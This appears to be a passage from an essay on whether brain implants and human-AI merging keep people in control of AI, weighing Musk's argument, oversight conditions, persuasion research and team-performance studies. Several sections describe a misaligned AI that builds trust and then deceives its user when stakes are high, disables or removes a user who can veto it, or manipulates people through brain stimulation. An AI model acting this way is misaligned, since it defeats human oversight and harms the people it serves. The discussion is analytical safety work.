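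Wheeler thinks designers should be wary of making smart tools that users stop noticing. He cites an experiment in which researchers altered pictures of cars too slightly for people to see the difference. A neural network that had correctly recognised the cars then classified the altered pictures as something else. If a similar network sorted people or situations for its user through a display they no longer noticed, its odd classifications could shape their behaviour before they realised anything was wrong. And if the tool counted as part of the user's mind, its mistakes would count as the user's own unconscious beliefs.

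Smart, Andrada and Clowes argue in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* that a tool can count as part of a person's mind even while the person is aware of it. If they are right, this would reduce Wheeler's problem, but someone who notices a tool may still not check its advice.

Checking also has a cost, which rises as the AI improves. Let *q* be the share of the adviser's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the woman catches, and *f* the share of good recommendations that she wrongly rejects. Her error rate is

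*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*f*.

If she simply obeyed, it would be *q*. Checking therefore reduces her errors only if

*qc* > (1 − *q*)*f*.

Suppose the adviser is wrong 2% of the time and she rejects 2% of its good advice. She has to catch more than 98% of its bad advice to do better than by always obeying. For small payments, she might reasonably stop checking.

The answer changes if some mistakes are much worse than others. If following bad advice does 100 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, checking is worthwhile if she catches at least about 1% of the bad advice. She could therefore act on a buzz from the adviser when paying taxi fares, but insist on written reasons before paying a deposit on a house.

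This calculation assumes that the adviser makes mistakes at random. An AI with aims of its own might give excellent advice for years, which would increase her trust in it, and mislead her only when a lot was at stake.

### Musk's argument that people would be the AI

Musk made his best-known argument that merging would solve the problem of control in an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. Its premises are roughly these:

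1. Advanced AI is dangerous if one company or a small group controls it, or if a dictator steals it.
2. Phones and computers are already a digital extension of each person, but the connection to them is too slow.
3. With a fast enough connection, the AI would cooperate with the cortex much as the cortex cooperates with the limbic system, an older part of the brain that Musk associates with instincts.
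4. Anyone who wants this connection can have it.

He concluded that nobody would need to fear an "evil dictator AI", because "we are the AI, collectively". He called this the best outcome he could think of and said somebody else might find a better one.

The first premise is reasonable. Musk told Altman that he was less worried about an AI developing a will of its own right away than about people misusing it. Giving everyone access could reduce the danger of misuse, because no group would then have a powerful AI that others lacked.

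But a person can have access to an AI without controlling it. Musk has said elsewhere, in a remark collected by organism.earth, that Google and all the people connected to it form "one giant cybernetic collective". Those people help shape the search engine with their questions, but none of them decides how it ranks the answers. A company that supplied the AI for millions of brain implants could change how it behaved for every user with a single update.

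Schneider (2024) also thinks that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, but warns that AI services from different companies might organise themselves into larger systems that nobody designed and that existing alignment methods cannot control. People could then collectively be part of the AI without being able to direct it, either individually or together.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Musk says he has never met anyone who wanted to get rid of their cortex or their limbic system. niplav objects that a future AI might be a more intelligent agent than the cortex, with different goals, whereas the limbic system is not. The two parts of the brain also evolved together and depend on the same body. An AI can run on other computers and continue after its user dies, so it has less reason to protect that user.

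Musk himself now seems to expect people to lose control within ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

### What happens if the AI has other aims

An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves actually want. niplav could not find a clear explanation of how a brain link would make a misaligned AI aligned. Someone at a keyboard can already correct an AI, rate its plans and inspect its workings. A link would let them do these things faster but would not give them a new way to change the AI's aims.

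A reader's comment below niplav's post quotes a comment by Carl Shulman, who thinks the plan is circular. People would need an aligned AI to link themselves to, and once they had one, they would no longer need the link to make it safe. That AI could also provide the link later if people still wanted it.

A misaligned AI has a reason to avoid, deceive or disable a user who can interfere with it, for example by vetoing a money transfer to a project that serves the AI's goal. niplav argues that this holds for almost any goal if the AI tries to achieve it as fully as possible, and that such an AI would therefore try to remove the human from the combined system. niplav assumes this kind of AI partly because other kinds are hard to describe mathematically. A less single-minded AI might tolerate a veto.

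The link would also give the AI access to the person. If the AI could stimulate the user's brain, it might be able to take control of them and act in the world through them. Merging would then give the AI more power over people instead of giving people more power over the AI.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in a comment on niplav's post that the best argument he had seen that brain interfaces could help with alignment was in Urban's long article on Neuralink, but that it had not convinced him. niplav then added a discussion of the article to the post and was not convinced either.

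### What supporters of merging can reply

Supporters can answer Shulman that alignment is a matter of degree. An AI might be safe enough to connect to but still understand poorly what its user wants. People often struggle to put their values into words, and brain recordings might supply information that their words leave out. In niplav's simplest version, the AI shows a person possible outcomes, reads from their brain how desirable each one seems, and looks for ways to bring about the one they find most desirable. But niplav doubts that the brain stores ultimate values separately from plans and habits in a form that an AI could use.

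A link might also help people supervise an AI. If they could follow its reasoning as it happened, they might notice a deceptive plan before the AI acted on it. Another suggestion is to leave short-term tasks to the AI and have people with implants do the long-term planning, since that is where dangerous plans are most likely to arise. The implant would then do more than speed up communication, but the idea is undeveloped, and nobody has shown that human planning could fit into an AI in this way.

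The most ambitious reply is that the AI does not have to begin as a separate agent. A reader of niplav's post quotes a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which considers an artificial extension of the brain that works on the same principles as the original and gradually integrates with it. A person who grew into such an extension might keep their values. The extension would be closer to A[E] than to A + E, so the objection about the AI's separate aims would not apply.

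The survey also gives reasons for doubt. Connecting a brain to a very different kind of program could change the person's values. Hugo de Garis argues that the electronic part would eventually have so much more processing power that the biological part would hardly matter. The combined system might then behave much like an AI on its own, even if it started as a person. Today's language models are also nothing like an extra piece of cortex, so extending a brain this way would require a different technology.

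Thinking through these arguments led niplav to value research on brain interfaces for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but niplav still ranks it below other approaches, such as work on understanding what happens inside AI systems.

The replies about values and supervision are the most practical, and they do not depend on a full merger. An AI could use a device that only recorded from the brain to learn what its user wanted, and the user could follow the AI's actions on a screen. The AI would learn a lot about its user's psychology, but it could not stimulate their neurons.

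### AI can influence people without an implant

Supporters of merging could also point out that AI can influence people without being in the brain, and recent experiments show how strong that influence can be. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was better at changing attitudes than laypeople and elite debaters. They also compared it with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to donate real money to charity.

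These conversations took place in writing, so the AI did not need a voice, a face or access to the brain. The participants could read each argument at their own pace and had time to doubt it.

The woman with the earpiece would know that the adviser was speaking and could ask for its reasons, but those reasons might be what persuaded her. Being able to doubt advice protects people only if they can also tell good arguments from bad ones. A personal adviser would also have years to learn what persuades its user.

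Altman also worries about this kind of influence. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), accidental persuasion by AI concerns him more than an intentional takeover. An AI that millions of people consult every day can change their views without planning to if it leans slightly in one direction.

### The extra risk of stimulating the brain

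With present technology, an AI could influence someone far more through an earpiece than through electrodes in the visual cortex. Clear narration conveys about 13 bits per second and can include arguments, flattery and lies. The letters that electrodes made Chen's monkeys see conveyed at most 0.3 bits each. A few flashes of light can have little influence on a user who hasn't already agreed to obey them.

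The danger would grow if engineers learned to evoke feelings, desires or beliefs. Vetere's experiment, which gave mice an artificial memory of a smell, shows that stimulation can in principle create a preference without giving a reason for it. It does not mean anyone could do this to a person today.

People have some defences against manipulative speech. niplav points out that humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them with words, but have no comparable experience of attacks on their neurons. A person can ask a friend about a suspicious argument, but might see no reason to ask about a desire that had been changed directly.

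An implant that both recorded and stimulated would add another risk, because the AI could observe the effect of each pulse and adjust the next one. A chatbot has to judge its success from what people write or do, but an AI with access to the brain might detect a change in mood or attention before the user was aware of it, and could try thousands of small variations to find what worked. It could do this without a theory of the neural code, just as Dadarlat's monkeys learned what the stimulation meant without one.

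People could also attack through the link. A hacker could break into it, or its manufacturer could change the software to serve advertisers or a government. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information if somebody had tampered with his notebook, and leave the question open. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person; with a brain implant, the two would be hard to tell apart.

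Engineers could reduce these risks by using separate devices for recording and stimulation, keeping a log that the AI cannot alter, and fitting a switch that cuts the power without relying on software. They could also build a stimulator that can produce only a few patterns, whose effects the user has already tested. niplav doubts that even a connection restricted to a few bits and one small area would be completely safe, because the parts of the brain are not neatly separated. Such a stimulator would probably still be much safer than an unrestricted one, but a wristband could deliver the same few messages without surgery.

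## Whether a faster channel keeps people in the loop

A person is in the loop when their own judgement can change what an AI system does, in time and for the better. Supporters of merging expect a faster link to keep people in that position. Suppose the trip-booking agent is about to pay a non-refundable deposit to a hotel in Portland, Maine, although its owner's meeting is in Portland, Oregon. She can put this right only if five conditions hold:

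1. She gets the relevant information, which includes the hotel's address as well as its price.
2. She understands it well enough to see that the hotel is in the wrong city.
3. She has time to respond before the money leaves her account.
4. She has the authority to change the outcome, so the agent cannot pay if she refuses.
5. She makes the outcome better by stepping in than it would have been without her.

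A faster channel helps a person mainly by saving time. It may also give her information when she cannot look at a screen. It does little to help her understand more, because comprehension already limits how fast people read. Her authority over the agent depends on how the system works, for example on whether her bank rejects payments she has not approved. Whether she improves the outcome depends on what she knows that the agent does not.

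The chance that she corrects any one of the agent's mistakes is

*P* = *p*(information) × *p*(understanding) × *p*(time) × *p*(authority) × *p*(right decision),

where each factor is the probability given that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the factors are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 0.9. She then corrects 13% of the mistakes. A link so fast that she never ran out of time would raise this to 16%, while a clearer explanation that tripled her chance of understanding would raise it to 39%. These numbers are invented, but a faster channel gains little whenever another factor is low, and nothing at all if she has no authority.

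### Reading 17 million lines

In November 2026 an AI produced a piece of work too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, had worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

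Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need

17,000,000 / (8 × 60 × 60) ≈ 590 days.

A channel ten times faster would cut this to 59 days. Both figures are low estimates, since a line of a formal proof can take much longer than a second to understand.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original.

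| Edition | Lines | At one line per second | At ten lines per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 590 days | 59 days |
| Readable | 300,000 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Compact | 76,000 | Under 3 days | About 2 hours |

The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original, so at the same reading speed it saves far more time than a tenfold faster channel would. For someone already reading the compact edition, the faster channel would save less than three more days.

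Machine checking saved even more, because nobody had to read either version to find out whether it was correct. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a computer compile all 175,187 files of the original, list the assumptions behind the theorems and recheck the steps with two separately written programs. The run finished without errors the day after the release. A test of the compact edition with six checking programs took five hours. By comparison, people can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it, as Anthropic noted when it published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

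### Someone still has to choose the statement

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. In ordinary notation, the Riemann hypothesis is that

if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2,

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of the complex number *s*. Suppose a careless programmer had restricted this to values of *s* with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the altered statement would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and nobody would have learned anything about the real problem.

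The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, took this risk seriously. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof meets four criteria, which match questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. The statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid without exploiting a flaw in Lean.

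Software did almost all the work on the last three. For instance, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. People had to judge only whether the statement itself was correct, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it. The statement takes under a minute to read on a screen, so a brain implant would have saved the experts almost no time.

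People can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. A faster channel could deliver the guide sooner, but a mathematician would still have to work through it.

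Most of what AI agents produce cannot be checked this way. No program can certify that a holiday will be enjoyable or that a drug will be safe, and even in science, testing is becoming the slow step. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Connecting a chemist's brain to an AI would not speed up the chemist's experiments.

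### Whether people improve the results

The hardest condition to check is whether a person makes the outcome better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which in outline is

*g* = (average score of the teams − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

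On average, the teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would score at about the 41st percentile of whichever worked better alone.

That average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54), according to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Teams still did much better than people alone (+0.64).

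*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The people must have overruled good advice too often. If they corrected a third of the AI's mistakes, for example, they must also have rejected about 18% of its correct answers to end at 69%. They saw the AI's advice and had the authority to reject it, but could not tell well enough when it was wrong.

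The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are dated, because AI has improved so much since. A newer project, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find and add new studies as they appear. In its October 2026 results, teams again did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the one from Vaccaro and colleagues, so the results are not good evidence that teams have got worse, but better AI has evidently not solved the problem.

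Some teams do beat both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard formula recommended how much stock to order, a language model revised the recommendation, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, a person using the formula without the language model or the language model using it without a person. The gain was very unlikely to be due to chance. So people can be useful at the end of a chain that includes an AI, at least when each step has a clear job.

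One reason teams succeed or fail is whether their members make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this in its theory as a correlation between human and machine errors. If a person and an AI make equally accurate estimates of a quantity, each with variance *σ*², the variance of their average is

*σ*²(1 + *ρ*)/2,

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, averaging halves the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it removes only a tenth.

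If a link that merges a person with an AI delivers the AI's opinion before the person has formed one, the two will probably make more similar errors, and the person's opinion will add less. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* cites a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues that found a similar effect in groups of people. Social influence reduced the variety of opinions and could make the group less accurate. For important decisions, it may be better to delay the AI's advice until the person has written down an answer.

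### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Supporters of human-AI teams have often used chess as an example. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, but people remained useful partners for computers for years afterwards. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at getting their computers to examine the right positions deeply.

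They did this with keyboards and mice. They were better than their opponents at deciding which position to examine and which computer to trust, and a faster connection to the machines would not have given their opponents that skill.

The advantage has since mostly disappeared. Chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs for days before each move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. The human player still has full information, plenty of time and the final say over each move, but can rarely improve on the program's choice.

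Other fields may differ from chess. A chess program has the complete rules and goal of the game, but an agent that books a trip may have no record that its owner hates early flights. People can still supply this kind of information even when the agent is better at everything else.

### Alpöge near the finish line

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof describes a similar change within a single project. He noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude toward a comparable situation in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this statement. Its timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, so the final stretch took about six weeks.

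This description comes from one person, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it is useful for identifying which conditions failed. Alpöge could see what Claude produced and could have stopped it at any time. By his own account, he could no longer keep up with its ideas or improve on them. Reading faster would have helped a little, but he would still have needed to understand steps that astonished him.

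His most valuable contribution also took few bits to convey. He pointed Claude to a promising combination of ideas, which can fit in a few paragraphs of ordinary text. According to Fortune (2026), Buzzard thinks knowing what to ask may be what keeps people in the loop in mathematics.

AI may need human guidance less often. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis after Anthropic employees told it to "take a real stab" at the problem and to "believe in yourself". It coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and produced 31 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 23 million words, which would take one person about 200 eight-hour days to read. To follow the work as it happened, a person would have had to read about 45 times faster than normal, without a break.

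### Google DeepMind's 88%

Evidence from AI companies suggests that people still matter a great deal in everyday work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly sped up the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of it.

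OpenAI has described a similar mixture, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its agents can complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one category, and the company says people are "still central" to AI development.

The 88% figure is good evidence that the work would suffer without people, which gives them some practical power over it, but it is weaker evidence that they are in control. "Steer or contribute" could mean redesigning a program or typing one sentence, and the figure does not measure how well the engineers understood the code they approved. Their power also depends on the AI's present weaknesses, so it will shrink as those weaknesses disappear.

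The time available for each change matters too. An engineer who spends six hours a day reviewing 12 changes has half an hour for each. If AI produces ten times as many changes and the engineer still has to steer all of them, each gets three minutes. A faster channel might save a few seconds of typing per change, but that would recover little of the 27 minutes of thinking time lost.

The situation may already be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is in some tension with the October report, but AI can contribute a lot to better models without yet making research faster from start to finish. People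 can also remain involved in most changes while AI does a growing share of the work.

### Where a close link could really help

The best case for coupling is in situations where a person already understands what is happening but has very little time. A veto works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm),

where the right-hand side is the time until the damage is done. A direct link to the brain could shorten the time to act and perhaps the time to notice.

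*EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (Haufe et al., 2011) found that electrodes on the scalp and leg could help detect a driver's intention to brake about 130 milliseconds before the pedal moved. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time, so braking that much earlier could prevent a collision. The experiment required no surgery, and an implant would have to be faster or more reliable to be worth the risk of surgery.

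False alarms could spoil the benefit. A detector that wrongly braked once every thousand seconds would do so more than three times an hour, which would be dangerous on a motorway. The same error rate would matter much less for an agent booking a hotel, because it would only pause for a moment. But that agent does not need such a fast veto. Its owner's bank could hold large payments for an hour, which would give her far more time to object than an extra 0.13 seconds.

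Slowing the AI down is harder when a rival is moving quickly. A commander whose opponent acts within seconds cannot wait an hour to decide. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, report that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain-computer interfaces partly to speed up decisions. But if both sides get faster links, each also has less time to respond to the other, so neither necessarily gains time to think.

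Early warnings are another promising use. An AI could alert its supervisor to a change before the supervisor would have looked, and a brain monitor could alert the AI when the supervisor stops paying attention. Erler and Müller describe devices that alert people when they get distracted, and a proposed adviser that would warn people when they are too tired to reason well about a moral decision. An agent could use the same fatigue signal to hold its difficult questions until the next morning.

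The evidence for attention monitors is mixed. Erler and Müller note that critics have questioned how reliably consumer headsets measure brain activity. Even an accurate measure of attention might not show whether a person is concentrating on their work or on their phone. A monitor may therefore be good enough for deciding when someone should take a break, but not for certifying that they have properly reviewed a dangerous plan.

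Erler and Müller also ask whether an "automatic" thought, over which a person has little control, could trigger a command. Designers could reduce this danger by letting people use the fast signal to stop the AI but never to authorise anything.

Sharing context is the most ambitious of these uses, and the only one that could directly help people improve the AI's decisions. People know many things they never think to tell an AI, such as that a certain hotel reminds them of a bad week, and this knowledge is the main reason a person might still add something to a team with a much stronger AI. If a device could record that the person reacted badly to a picture of the hotel, the AI could ask why and avoid similar hotels.

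An agent can get most context without electrodes, though, by drawing on its owner's calendar, messages and past choices and asking about the rest. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. When the scientists were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task required more expertise. Ordinary text therefore lets people concentrate where they expect to be useful, although the study did not test whether each follow-up improved the result.

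### Implant trials against the pace of AI

Even a useful interface might arrive too late to keep people in the loop. Neuralink's three-year speech trial should finish in October 2028, and the company may not implant a device in a healthy person until 2030. These schedules are normal for medical devices because some harms appear only after an implant has been in the brain for a long time.

AI is advancing much faster. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that pace continued, AI would make about six years of progress at the old rate during the three-year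 speech trial, or four to nine years across METR's range.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Google's October finding of no significant speed-up is a reason to take those possibilities seriously. But recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s.

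If the forecasts of fast AI progress are right, healthy people will not have proven implants in time to supervise the AI systems that matter most. If AI progress is much slower, implants could mature first, but they would still need to give a supervisor something that a screen, a voice and a pause button cannot.

Sensory training fits the pace of AI releases better than brain implants do. People took hours or weeks to learn the phonemic sleeve and the feelSpace belt. Someone could learn to recognize a few warning signals from an AI agent between one model's release and the next, using hardware that already exists.

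But the AI behind those signals would keep changing. Suppose a wristband buzzes whenever the agent is unsure, and its owner learns that the agent gets 2% of payments wrong when there is no buzz. A new model might get 4% of them wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase with a standard statistical test, she would have to check about 400 of these payments carefully. At five a day this would take 80 days, and by then she might have another new model. She would not have to relearn a spending limit at the bank, because it restricts what any model can spend from the day it takes effect.
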